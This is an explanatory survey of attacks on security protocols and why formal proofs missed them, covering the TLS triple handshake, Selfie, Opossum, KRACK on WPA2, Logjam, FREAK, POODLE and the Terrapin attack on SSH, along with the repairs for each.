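The session hash is a fingerprint of all the handshake messages up to the one that carries the pre-master secret, including the certificates. Because the browser hashes the attacker's certificate while the target hashes its own, they calculate different master secrets. When the browser tries to resume, the target cannot verify its messages, and the attack stops at the second handshake. This repair, too, works only if both ends support it. Under RFC 7627, clients are to disable renegotiation on any session they resume without this protection.

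### How a proof about a protocol works

By 2014, cryptographers had proved several versions of the TLS handshake secure. Bhargavan and colleagues explained why their attack did not contradict these proofs. Most of the proofs covered neither resumption nor renegotiation. One covered only resumption and another only renegotiation, but the attack needed both. A verified TLS program called miTLS supported both, but its proof left it to the application to handle a change of partner correctly. Stebila's *On the security of TLS renegotiation* likewise notes that the first proof of the full TLS protocol covered only its core.

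Such proofs are part of formal analysis, which uses a mathematical model to prove that a design has a stated property or to find an attack on it. Researchers use two main kinds of model.

In a symbolic model, encryption is perfect and messages are expressions such as enc(k, S), which stands for the key k encrypted for the server S. The attacker controls the network and can derive new expressions only by fixed rules, for instance by decrypting enc(k, A) with A's private key or encrypting any known k for anyone.

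Take a tiny protocol in which a client C picks a key k and sends it, encrypted, to a server. The property to prove is that whenever two honest parties hold the same key, each has recorded the other as its partner. The attacker runs a server, A, and the search finds this sequence:

1. C decides to talk to A and sends enc(k, A).
2. A decrypts the message and learns k.
3. A encrypts k for an honest server and sends enc(k, S).
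4. S decrypts the message and uses k.

C and S now hold the same key, but C has recorded A as its partner, so the property fails. This is a simplified version of the first step of the triple handshake. To repair the protocol, each end can hash the key together with the server's name, so that C uses h(k, A) and S uses h(k, S). No rule in the model makes these equal, so this attack is no longer possible in the model. The extended master secret works the same way.

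Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin search for such sequences automatically, across an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions. They can return a proof or an attack, but for a complex protocol they may need a lot of human guidance or never finish. Once researchers gave ProVerif a model that included both resumption and renegotiation, it reconstructed the triple handshake attack by itself.

Symbolic models can miss attacks because they assume perfect encryption. A basic model of Diffie–Hellman, for instance, assumes a properly chosen prime, so it leaves out the attacker's use of 42, which isn't prime.

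Computational models come closer to real cryptography by treating messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a realistic amount of computing time. A proof usually takes the form of a game in which the attacker interacts with the protocol and then receives either the real session key or a random string of the same length, chosen by coin toss. The attacker must guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which the chance of a correct guess exceeds one half.

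The proof replaces the real secrets with random ones in small steps, until the two cases are identical and the attacker can only guess. If the attacker can notice the i-th replacement with probability at most εᵢ, the total advantage is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. For example, if the attacker can notice each of three replacements with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 3 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each bound εᵢ assumes something, such as that the encryption is hard to break. The tool CryptoVerif helps researchers construct these proofs.

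A computational proof can quantify the risk, but it takes more work than a symbolic proof for a protocol with many options. In both methods, a person decides which protocol features to include and how to state the property to be proved.

### Analysing TLS 1.3 before its release

The IETF working group invited researchers to analyse TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft. Earlier versions had been repeatedly attacked and repaired when millions of people were already using them.

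The need to prove TLS 1.3 secure influenced its design. Earlier versions encrypted part of the handshake and the user's data with the same keys, which made standard proof methods hard to apply even though nobody had a practical attack. The slides *TLS 1.3*, on cooperation between engineers and academics, present the separation of these keys as a case study and report at least three security proofs of working drafts.

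Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin (*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, 2016). They proved that it keeps session keys secret, authenticates the server and any client that presents a certificate, and prevents anyone from altering the handshake unnoticed. The model included resumption and its interaction with the other types of handshake.

Cremers and colleagues then added delayed client authentication to their model, a feature the working group wanted for a later draft. It lets a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake, as renegotiation did in older versions. Using Tamarin, they found an attack much like the triple handshake. The attacker has one session with the victim and another with an honest server, and resumes both while copying the random numbers and session labels across. When the honest server asks for a certificate, the attacker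 passes the request to the victim. In the modelled design, the victim signed a fingerprint of the handshake that was the same on both connections, so the attacker could forward the signature and impersonate the victim.

The researchers reported the flaw to the working group. In the published standard, the fingerprint that the client signs also covers the Finished messages. These depend on the keys, which differ between the two connections, so the attacker cannot reuse the signature. They found the flaw by analysis before anybody deployed the feature, and the repair required no transition period in which old and new programs had to work together.

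Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi analysed a later draft of TLS 1.3 with both ProVerif and CryptoVerif. Some analyses of TLS 1.3 also ruled out the triple handshake attack when a server offers version 1.2 alongside it, according to *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a post on Kobeissi's blog, nadim.computer.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018. A revised edition, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, appeared in July 2026 and formally replaced the TLS 1.2 standard and RFC 7627.

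### A client that talks to itself

*Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) described an attack that the proofs of TLS 1.3 had missed. Two computers that already share a secret key can use it in the handshake instead of certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key and each sometimes acts as the client and sometimes as the server. When Alice opens a connection to Bob, an attacker who controls the network sends her messages back to her own machine, where her server program is listening. The server program has the right key, so it answers correctly, and the attacker sends its answers back to her client program. The client program completes the handshake and reports a connection to Bob, who has received nothing.

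The attack works only on external keys, which the two parties obtained by some means other than an earlier handshake. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated it with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program. Google's BoringSSL did not offer handshakes with external keys, so its users were not exposed.

The missing property was that each end knows which holder of the key it is talking to. A valid message shows only that the sender has the key, and both Alice and Bob have it. Cryptographers already knew of such reflection attacks on other protocols.

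Kobeissi explained in a 2019 post why his team had missed the attack. Their symbolic model counted authentication as correct if the key belonged to the parties involved, so it accepted a client authenticating to itself. Their computational model assigned each key to one client and one server, which never swapped roles. That assumption prevents the attack, but the TLS standard did not include it.

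He also argued that Selfie matters little in practice, because a web browser that receives its own request instead of a reply cannot use it, and the connection fails. In his view, the analyses were right to focus on attacks that could expose whole sessions, and they may be why the remaining attacks on TLS 1.3 are so marginal.

This is persuasive for browsers, but Drucker and Gueron point out that TLS with shared keys also suits networks in which every node is both a client and a server. There, a reflected request can make sense. If Alice asks Bob to store a backup, her own server may store it and confirm, and she will wrongly believe that a second copy exists.

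It is also hard to know how much of the improvement in TLS 1.3 came from the proofs. Its designers removed renegotiation, RSA key exchange and many old algorithms, which would have prevented several earlier attacks anyway. The attack on delayed authentication is better evidence that formal analysis helped, because the feature was new and the tool found a specific flaw in it.

Drucker and Gueron's preferred remedy is to give every participant a unique identity and mix both identities into the handshake. For TLS 1.3 they also suggest using external keys only together with server certificates, or limiting each key to one client and one server. Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce that one-client, one-server limit.

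### Two ways to start TLS

Another attack, announced in July 2025, exploits messages sent before the TLS handshake begins. Merget, Erinola and colleagues, in *Opossum Attack*, studied services that offer two ways of starting TLS. With implicit TLS, used by ordinary HTTPS websites, the client connects to a dedicated port and encryption starts at once. With opportunistic TLS, the client connects to the older, unencrypted port, exchanges some plain messages and then asks to switch. An attacker can connect a client that is using one method to a server that is using the other:

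1. The victim's browser connects to a website's HTTPS port to request a page called /cat. The attacker holds back its ClientHello.
2. The attacker connects to the server's unencrypted port, requests /dog and asks to switch to TLS.
3. The server agrees and waits for a ClientHello. The attacker delivers the browser's.
4. The attacker relays the handshake unchanged. The certificate is genuine and the Finished messages match.
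5. The server sends the dog page over the encrypted connection, since it still owes a reply to the request from step 2. The attacker delays this page until the browser has asked for /cat, and the browser displays it as the answer.

If the connection continues, every later reply can also be matched to the wrong request. The attacker can replace a download with another file from the same server, or make the browser accept a cookie that logs the victim in to the attacker's account. The attack works even though no major browser supports opportunistic TLS.

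The Opossum attack closely resembles the 2009 attack, since in both the server has received something before the handshake that the browser has no record of. The 2009 attacker could stop in the middle of a line so that the victim's cookie was added to the attacker's request, whereas the Opossum attacker must send a complete request. Ray and Dispensa wrote in 2009 that the right long-term solution was to bind TLS more carefully to the protocols that run over it. RFC 5746 only bound one TLS handshake to another, so it doesn't help against Opossum, which involves a single handshake. Every TLS message in the attack is correct, so a proof about the handshake alone would not reveal the problem.

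TLS has a label that lets the two ends agree on the application protocol. After an earlier attack called ALPACA, which redirected clients to servers of a different type, the IETF recommended that servers check the label strictly. The Opossum attack passes this check because both ways of starting TLS use the same label.

A protocol is affected if the way TLS starts determines which end sends the first message after the handshake. Merget and colleagues found this difference in HTTP 1.1, FTP and five protocols used for email or newsgroups. Five others, including the database protocol PostgreSQL, support both ways of starting TLS but are unaffected because the same end always sends first. IMAP, one of the seven affected protocols, numbers its requests and replies, so a client can match each reply to its request.

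An Internet-wide scan found few websites at risk. Among 328 million servers across 35 ports, 20,121 accepted opportunistic TLS for HTTP, and 16,618 of those were on the port used for network printing. Merget and colleagues could confirm an exploitable combination for only 539 domain names. More than three million mail and file servers met the conditions, but IMAP accounts for nearly half of that count, and the researchers have a practical exploit only for HTTP.

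Technology Innovation Institute's *Opossum Attack* (2025), the announcement by the lead researcher's employer, overstates the exposure of websites by describing the flaw as one in the standards that affects all implementations. A web server can conform without offering the upgrade, and most do not offer it. The damage also depended on the implementation. Apache departed from the standard by expecting the body of the attacker's request after the handshake, and in a demonstration the researchers used this to steal a victim's cookies. Three other programs they tested did not have this additional weakness.

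A new label for opportunistic TLS would let servers detect the mismatch, but only once both clients and servers adopted it. Merget and colleagues prefer to abolish opportunistic TLS, although some protocols, such as FTP, would first need an official standard for implicit TLS. On the web, server makers can act alone, as Apache did by removing the upgrade feature, which protects its users without any change to their browsers.

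## Why did the security proof of WPA2 not prevent key reinstallation?

Almost every password-protected Wi-Fi network relied on WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2), a security protocol in the IEEE 802.11 standard, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced KRACK (key reinstallation attack) in October 2017. The attack let someone within radio range decrypt much of what a device sent. Researchers had published a security proof for the WPA2 handshake in 2005, and for more than a decade nobody had found a better attack on the design than guessing passwords. The proof, like those for TLS, left out the part of the protocol that the attack used. It covered how two devices agree on a key but not when they start using it.

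### The four-way handshake

A phone or laptop (the client) joins a network through an access point, usually a router. Both already hold a master key, which on a home network comes from the password. In the four-way handshake, each checks that the other has the master key, and they agree on a fresh session key:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number and calculates the session key from the master key, both random numbers and the hardware addresses of the two devices. It sends its random number to the access point.
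3. The access point calculates the same session key. It then sends the client an encrypted copy of the group key, which all clients on the network share for broadcast messages.
4. The client confirms that message 3 has arrived and installs the session key. The access point installs it when the confirmation arrives.

Installing a key means starting to encrypt with it. Each packet also needs a nonce, a number that a device must use only once with a given key. WPA2 uses a counter as the nonce and resets it to its initial value whenever a device installs a key.

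Radio messages often get lost. If the access point does not receive message 4, the client's reply to message 3, it sends message 3 again because either message may have been lost. The standard therefore has clients accept message 3 even after they have installed the keys. The standard's original text described how to process the handshake messages but not when. A later amendment added a diagram of the client's states, in which the client installs the keys every time it receives a valid message 3.

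### How the attack resets the nonce

Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, calls the idea "rather trivial in hindsight". The attack works like this:

1. The attacker imitates the access point on another radio channel and relays messages between it and the client. The imitation uses the real access point's hardware address, because otherwise the two ends would calculate different session keys.
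2. The attacker lets messages 1 to 3 through but blocks message 4. The client has installed the session key and starts sending data with nonces 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. The access point receives no confirmation and sends message 3 again. The attacker can hold this message back for as long as they like before delivering it.
4. The client accepts the message, installs the same session key again and resets the nonce. Its next packets use nonces 1, 2 and 3 for a second time.

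The attacker cannot replay the first copy of message 3, because it contains a counter and the client rejects old values. The new copy comes from the real access point and has a higher counter value, so the client accepts it. This can also happen without an attacker if interference destroys message 4.

Reusing a nonce is dangerous because of how WPA2 encrypts. Its usual method, CCMP, turns the key and the nonce into a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, and combines this with the packet by XOR. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The receiver applies the same keystream again to recover the packet. If two packets have the same key and nonce, they also have the same keystream, as in this four-bit example:

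| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 1010 | 0011 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| Encrypted packet | 1100 | 0101 |

Suppose the attacker can guess that the first plaintext is 1010, perhaps because it is a routine network message. XORing it with the first encrypted packet, 1100, gives the keystream, 0110. XORing the keystream with the second encrypted packet, 0101, gives the secret second plaintext, 0011. Even if the attacker knows neither plaintext, XORing the two encrypted packets cancels the keystream and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts, which is often enough to work out both when they contain ordinary English.

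An attacker who can decrypt packets can also take over a connection to an unencrypted website and insert malicious code into its pages. TLS still protects connections to HTTPS sites. Nonce reuse also lets the attacker forge packets if the network uses TKIP or GCMP, two other encryption methods that Wi-Fi allows.

### What the proof covered

On the day of the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the attack was possible despite a formal proof. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the parts of the Wi-Fi protocol separately and then combined the results. Stanford Security Lab's overview of the method, *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, lists authentication and secrecy as the properties proved. In the handshake, authentication means the client and the access point correctly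 identify each other, and secrecy means nobody else learns the session key. The same research programme had found vulnerabilities in the Wi-Fi standard, and the standards body adopted its suggested fixes.

In KRACK, the attacker never learns the session key and cannot forge the handshake messages that the key protects, so both properties in the proof still hold. Vanhoef and Piessens therefore said that their attack did not contradict the proof. The proof's model did not include key installation, so the proof could not show that a device installs each key only once.

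A separate proof showed that CCMP is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. That condition depended on when the handshake installed keys, which neither proof examined. Vanhoef thinks the flaw went unnoticed for so long partly because nobody had combined the two proofs.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which was enough to hide KRACK:

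- It did not represent the properties of the encryption that uses the session key.
- It included the group key's sequence number but none of the other counters.
- It treated each handshake as a straight sequence of messages, with no way back to message 3 after the end.

The 2005 proof also included the claim that the group key's sequence number only increases, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. Vanhoef's defence of the proof is therefore convincing for the session key but somewhat generous for the group key. A reader could also have expected the proof to cover resent messages, since according to its abstract it holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies".

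### Why some devices suffered more than others

Vanhoef tested eleven combinations of client software and hardware, and seven were vulnerable to the attack on the four-way handshake. The table includes wpa_supplicant, a Wi-Fi program common on Linux. Android uses a modified version.

| Client | Accepts message 3 again? | Result of the attack on the four-way handshake |
|---|---|---|
| wpa_supplicant 2.3, MediaTek, OS X 10.9.5, macOS 10.12 | Yes | Reuses nonces |
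| wpa_supplicant 2.4 and later, Android 6.0.1 | Yes | Installs an all-zero key |
| OpenBSD 6.1 | Yes | Vulnerable with one of two wireless cards tested |
| Windows 7, Windows 10, iOS 10.3.1 | No | Not vulnerable |

Windows and iOS ignored the resent message, which violated the standard but protected their users from this attack. The next version of iOS, iOS 11, was vulnerable.

All eleven clients were vulnerable to a related attack on the handshake that distributes a new group key. The attack makes a client reinstall the group key and reset the counter it uses to recognise old broadcast messages. The attacker can then replay those messages but cannot decrypt the client's own traffic this way.

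Linux and Android were affected most because the standard also suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it, which is normally a sensible precaution. When wpa_supplicant 2.4 or 2.5 received message 3 again, it read the cleared memory and installed an all-zero key. The attacker then knew the key and could read the traffic. Vanhoef estimated that half of all Android phones had this fault.

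A developer of wpa_supplicant had noticed the all-zero key in 2015 and written a fix, which went into version 2.6. The developers considered only messages lost through interference, so they did not treat the fix as urgent or add it to older versions. The fix was also incomplete, because an attacker could bypass it by inserting a forged message 1 before the resent message 3. Message 1 is the only handshake message without a cryptographic check against forgery.

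Vanhoef first suspected the flaw while rereading OpenBSD's function for installing a key and wondering what would happen if the program called it twice. After testing several products, Vanhoef was still not sure whether the cause was a set of separate bugs. Discussions with vendors in July 2017 then showed how widespread the weakness was and that the protocol itself was at fault. CERT/CC, which had coordinated the DNS repair in 2008, notified a wider group of vendors on 28 August.

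### A patch that works with old devices

A patched client still accepts message 3 and replies to it, but does not reinstall a key already in use. It sends the same messages at the same times as before, so it works with unpatched access points. The patch protects the client against the main attack even if the access point is unpatched, whereas the TLS repairs of 2010 and 2015 protected a connection only if both ends supported them.

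Patching an ordinary home router did not protect an old phone. Most home routers needed no patch for KRACK, because they lacked the fast roaming and repeater features that would have made them vulnerable. An access point can protect unpatched clients by never resending message 3, but this may make connections fail more often when the signal is poor.

KRACK does not fit neatly into the classification of flaws used so far. The standard's diagram specified the unsafe behaviour, so the flaw counts as required. Implementers normally cannot avoid a required flaw without losing compatibility, but here no other device could detect whether the client had reset its nonce. A careful team could therefore have avoided the flaw from the start by departing from one step of the diagram.

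The first official repair to the standard still allowed attackers to make clients reinstall the group key, as The Register reported in October 2018. In *Release the Kraken*, published that year, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the repair using a power-saving feature. A sleeping client misses changes to the group key, so the access point sends it the current one when it wakes up. The client then installs that key without going through the handshakes that the first attacks had used. Apple's patches for macOS and iOS had also contained errors, which the company later fixed.

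### Testing the repair with a new proof

Nobody had formally shown that the patched design worked until 2020, when Cremers and colleagues modelled it in Tamarin, a tool researchers had already used on TLS 1.3. Their model covered both handshakes, the sleep feature, resent messages and data encryption, and it needed seven state machines (descriptions of what a device does next in each situation).

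The usual assumption of perfect encryption would have hidden the damage from a repeated nonce, so Cremers and colleagues added a rule that gives the attacker the key as soon as two different messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce. This rule gives the attacker more power than KRACK does, since KRACK doesn't reveal the session key, but a proof of security against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one.

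Without patches, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks. Cremers and colleagues then added two patches: a client never resets the nonce of a key it is already using, and it deletes the group key before going to sleep. They proved that, with these patches, the master, session and group keys stay secret and the client and the access point authenticate each other. The proof assumes that the attacker does not already have the relevant master keys, for instance from watching someone type the Wi-Fi password. It has about 70 intermediate and final results, nearly all of which Tamarin proved automatically in about two hours.

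The proof leaves uncertain whether the repair prevents every replay of broadcast messages. A client that reinstalls the group key might accept an old broadcast message again without any key becoming public, so the key's secrecy does not rule out such a replay. Cremers and colleagues neither found such an attack on the repaired protocol nor proved that none exists.

The proof also could not rule out errors in individual products. For example, an implementation error called Kr00k caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep sending data after a client had disconnected.

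### Design flaws after KRACK

In 2021 Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a collection of attacks on the way Wi-Fi splits large packets into fragments and combines small ones. Some used programming errors, but three flaws came from checks missing in the standard. For instance, the standard did not require a receiver to check that all fragments of a packet were encrypted with the same key, so an attacker could mix fragments from different packets. It also did not require devices to protect the flag that marks a combined packet, so an attacker could change the flag and make a receiver misread the contents. WPA3, the successor to WPA2, had the same flaws.

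*AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu et al., February 2026) describes attacks on client isolation, which is supposed to stop devices on the same Wi-Fi network from attacking one another. The 802.11 standard does not define this feature, so each vendor designed its own version. Every router and network tested was vulnerable to at least one attack. *AirSnitch* traces the attacks to three weaknesses: poor management of the keys for broadcast messages, isolation that often applies to hardware addresses or Internet addresses but not both, and networks that do not track a client's identity consistently. An attacker who combines these weaknesses can gain a full man-in-the-middle position.

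Vendors designed isolation separately, without a shared specification that could spread one mistake to all of them, but also without an agreed definition of what isolation should guarantee. Their designs were inconsistent and often incomplete. Diversity helped somewhat, since an attack that works on one router may fail on another, but every tested design was vulnerable to at least one attack.

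## How can an attacker make two secure programs agree on weak encryption?

In the attacks on TLS and Wi-Fi described so far, the attacker mostly worked around sound encryption. In a downgrade attack, the attacker interferes with the opening messages so that both ends use a weaker protocol version or algorithm than the strongest they both support, and then breaks the weaker one.

Programs negotiate which encryption to use because their makers update them at different times. In TLS 1.2, the client's first message, the ClientHello, gives the newest TLS version the client supports and lists its cipher suites (named combinations of algorithms for exchanging keys and encrypting data). The client and server don't share a key yet, so an attacker between them can delete the strong cipher suites from the list, and even a correctly implemented server will choose from what is left.

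TLS checks the offer only at the end of the handshake, through the checksums in the Finished messages. The key for those checksums comes from the exchange that the attacker has just weakened, so an attacker who can break that exchange before the handshake ends can also forge the checksums. The Finished messages therefore protect the negotiation only if the weakest key exchange the attacker can force takes longer to break than the handshake lasts.

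### Logjam

American export rules in the 1990s restricted strong cryptography, so SSL 3.0 (the predecessor of TLS) and TLS 1.0 included "export-grade" suites, in which Diffie–Hellman primes had at most 512 bits. The rules lapsed, but many servers still supported these suites in 2015 to accommodate old clients. Modern browsers did not offer or accept the suites, but Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker could still use them against these browsers. They called the attack Logjam.

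In Diffie–Hellman, the server signs the prime p, the base g and its public value P = g^s mod p (s is its secret), together with the two random numbers from the handshake. The signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite, and the message has the same format in ordinary and export-grade handshakes. The attack uses this gap:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The attacker changes the offer to export-grade Diffie–Hellman only.
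2. The server accepts. The attacker changes its reply to name the ordinary suite.
3. The server sends its 512-bit prime, g and P with a genuine signature, which the attacker passes on unchanged. The browser takes the short prime for the server's normal choice.
4. The browser sends its own public value and its Finished message. The attacker works out s from P, calculates the keys and forges the server's Finished message.
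5. The attacker reads and writes on the connection in the server's place.

Step 4 requires solving a discrete logarithm, which means finding s from g^s mod p. In the best known method, most of the computation depends only on the prime. For example, if p = 23 and g = 5, the attacker first finds that 5² leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 23, and that 5¹⁶ leaves 3. If a server then sends P = 12, the attacker factors 12 into 2 × 2 × 3 and adds the exponents to get s = 2 + 2 + 16 = 20. The same two results help against every other server that uses 23.

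For a 512-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues needed about a week on a large cluster, or roughly ten years of work for a single processor core. After that, they could compute each secret in a median of 70 seconds. The week's work was worthwhile because so many servers shared a prime. Of the popular sites with export-grade Diffie–Hellman, 82 per cent used a prime that the Apache web server had included since 2005, and 10 per cent used one from the encryption module mod_ssl. The other 8 per cent used 463 different primes, each of which would have taken the attacker another week.

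Using different primes meant the attack needed more computation, but choosing them introduced new mistakes. About 4,800 of some 70,000 primes in the scans lacked a recommended safety property. Some servers combined such a prime with a short secret, and the researchers recovered the secrets of 159 of these servers with a method that needed less computation.

Seventy seconds is long for a handshake, but the attacker had ways to gain time. Firefox waited indefinitely if it received occasional warning messages, while the other browsers tested gave up after a minute. Command-line programs such as git often wait much longer. To save time, some browsers also sent their first request before receiving the server's Finished message. An attacker could record that request, which often contains a password or cookie, and decrypt it later.

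In March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Of these sites, 92 per cent used one of the two precomputed primes. Among 14.3 million servers with certificates that browsers trust, 4.9 per cent supported it. The paper's introduction gives 3.4 per cent, but its counts of servers using those two primes alone add up to about 653,000, or 4.6 per cent, so 4.9 per cent is more plausible.

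The standard dictated what the server signed, so no single maker could correct the signature. But it did not require anyone to support export-grade suites or accept short primes. Microsoft's web server, IIS, did not support the 512-bit suites, and operators of other servers could switch them off. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. Either change blocked the attack even if the other end stayed the same, so implementation diversity protected users wherever one end had already made the safer choice.

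Sharing primes is risky even without a downgrade. Adrian and colleagues estimated that precomputation for a 1024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years, which they thought a state could plausibly manage. Breaking one common prime of that size would let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites. Breaking a second would do the same for 66 per cent of servers that use IPsec, a protocol for private networks.

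### FREAK and POODLE

FREAK, announced two months before Logjam, did the same to RSA key exchange. In an export-grade RSA handshake, the server also sends a temporary 512-bit RSA key, which it signs. The attacker changes the client's offer from ordinary to export-grade RSA and passes the temporary key on to the client. A client that asked for ordinary RSA should reject this key, because the standard forbids servers from sending one in that case. OpenSSL and the TLS libraries of Apple and Microsoft accepted it.

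FREAK exploited a shared implementation error, and a client that followed the standard was safe. Breaking the temporary key took several hours, but many servers reused the same key until they restarted. The protocol's design also contributed to the attack. Adrian and colleagues point out that a signature covering the cipher suite would have stopped both FREAK and Logjam.

POODLE, which three Google researchers published in October 2014, exploited a browser behavior that no standard required. TLS lets a server answer a newer client with an older version, but some faulty servers broke off the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. Browser makers worked around this by retrying with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 from 1996. An attacker only had to block the first few attempts to force the browser down to SSL 3.0. The last attempt was an unaltered handshake, so its Finished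 messages matched.

SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks and fills up the last block with padding. The final byte gives the padding's length, but the other padding bytes can have any value, and the integrity check does not cover them. The attacker runs a script in the victim's browser, for instance by inserting it into an unencrypted page. The script sends requests to the target site and adjusts their length so that the last block is all padding and an unknown byte of the login cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.

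The attacker then replaces the last block with a copy of that earlier block. With 16-byte blocks, the server accepts the request only if the copy's final byte decrypts to 15, which happens once in 256 attempts on average. Decryption includes an XOR with the preceding encrypted block, so an accepted request reveals the cookie byte:

cookie byte = 15 XOR a XOR b

Here a and b are the final bytes of the encrypted blocks just before the copy and the original, respectively. The attacker can see both. Recovering a 16-character cookie takes about 4,096 requests. TLS fixes the value of every padding byte so that the receiver can check it. Some F5 and A10 load balancers skipped the check, so attackers could use POODLE against them without a downgrade.

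### What the defences cover

RFC 7507, published in 2015, lets a browser mark a retry with an older version by adding a dummy entry to its list of cipher suites, similar to the one used in the 2010 repair of renegotiation. A server that sees this entry and supports a newer version than the one offered refuses the connection. If the attacker deletes the entry, the Finished messages no longer match. The entry does not stop an attacker from changing the list of cipher suites in a first attempt.

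TLS 1.3 adds a marker that lets clients detect a downgrade. If a server supports version 1.3 but receives an offer of only an older version, it ends its random number with a fixed eight-byte value beginning with the letters DOWNGRD. A client that supports 1.3 aborts if it finds this value, because the two ends should have agreed on 1.3. In Diffie–Hellman handshakes, the server signs its random number, so the attacker cannot remove the marker even by breaking a weak key exchange. In ordinary RSA handshakes, the server signs nothing, and only the Finished messages protect the marker.

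In TLS 1.3, the server signs a fingerprint of the whole handshake up to that point, including the client's offer and the chosen suite. This fixes the flaw that Logjam exploited, and the proofs of TLS 1.3 cover the fix. An attacker could avoid the new signature by forcing the connection down to TLS 1.2, so version 1.3 also needs the marker.

| Defence | Stops Logjam? | Stops FREAK? | Stops POODLE? | Works if only one end adopts it? |
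|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback signal (RFC 7507) | No | No | Yes | No |
| TLS 1.3 marker | If both ends support 1.3 | If both ends support 1.3 | If both ends support 1.3 | No |
| Signature over the whole handshake | Yes | Yes | No, since the retry is unaltered | No |
| Removal of the weak option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simplest defence is to remove every weak option. Before the Logjam attack, browser makers had removed export-grade cipher suites, but their browsers still accepted export-grade primes under an ordinary suite's name. TLS 1.3 allows only a fixed list of Diffie–Hellman parameters, and the IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 in June 2015. Removing weak options leaves some old devices unable to connect. Some designers would abolish the choice of algorithms altogether.

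### Terrapin

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote servers and control them. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that a man-in-the-middle could delete messages from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either end detecting it. One of those messages lists security features that the server supports, so deleting it downgrades the connection's security.

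Each end of an SSH connection counts the messages it sends and receives. Once encryption starts, the integrity check on each message covers its number, so a missing message should make the next check fail. But SSH starts counting before encryption and did not reset the counters when encryption began. The server's signature also covers only selected handshake messages. It leaves out messages of a type called IGNORE, which the standard requires every program to accept and disregard at any time. The attacker inserts one of these early and deletes one message later:

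| Message to the client | Server's number | Number the client expects |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| IGNORE, from the attacker | none | 1 |
| Key exchange reply | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to new keys | 2 | 3 |
| *Encryption starts* | | |
| List of features | 3 | deleted by the attacker |
| Start of login | 4 | 4 |

The numbers agree again by the time the client checks them. Without the list, the client may log in with a weaker signature algorithm or omit a defence that hides the timing of keystrokes. The attacker usually cannot delete more, because the login would then never begin. Damien Miller, a developer of the widely used SSH program OpenSSH, calls the practical impact limited in the slides *SSH*.

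The consequences were worse for AsyncSSH, a Python library with an additional programming error. An attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim in to that account and read what the victim typed.

Both weaknesses were in SSH's original design, but they became exploitable only with encryption modes that OpenSSH's developers introduced in 2012 and 2013 and other makers copied. AES-GCM, another common mode, was immune because it keeps its own counter. In October 2023, an Internet-wide scan found 15.2 million SSH servers, of which 71.6 per cent supported an affected mode and 63.2 per cent listed one first. Earlier proofs did not reveal the flaw because they relied on the assumption that both counters start at zero when encryption begins. In 2015, Cédric Fournet described a similar weakness in a draft of TLS 1.3, and the designers of TLS went back to resetting the counters.

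The repair, strict key exchange, does the same for SSH. *SSH Strict KEX extension* (Miller, 2025) describes its two rules. Both ends reset their counters whenever new keys take effect, and they disconnect if any unnecessary message arrives during the first key exchange. Each end announces its support through a dummy entry in its list of algorithms. The server's signature covers these lists, so an attacker cannot delete the entries unnoticed. By November 2025, two years after most makers had adopted it, the repair was a working-group draft intended to become an IETF standard.

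The repair protects a connection only if both the client and the server have it, as Bäumer and colleagues warn on the attack's website. If 80 per cent of clients and 80 per cent of servers had the repair, and they connected at random, only 64 per cent of connections would use it. An administrator who cannot wait for the other end to be patched can switch off the affected modes.

By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors that the researchers had notified had released patches, but installing them took longer. The last direct count by Bäumer and colleagues, on 5 January 2024, found more than 3.4 million patched servers, equal to about 22 per cent of the number in their October scan. An early count by Shadowserver, an organisation that scans the Internet for security problems, found nearly 11 million vulnerable servers, about 52 per cent of those scanned, according to SC Media's *Novel Terrapin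 attack could impact millions of SSH servers*.

Version numbers are a poor substitute for a newer count of servers that lack the repair. In a February 2026 mailing-list discussion, Chris Rapier reported almost 6.8 million servers running OpenSSH 7.4, which is years older than the repair. Bern (2026), in *OpenSSH deployment trivia*, replied that this version belongs to an edition of Enterprise Linux that can still receive security fixes without changing the version number it reports. Some of those servers may therefore have the repair.

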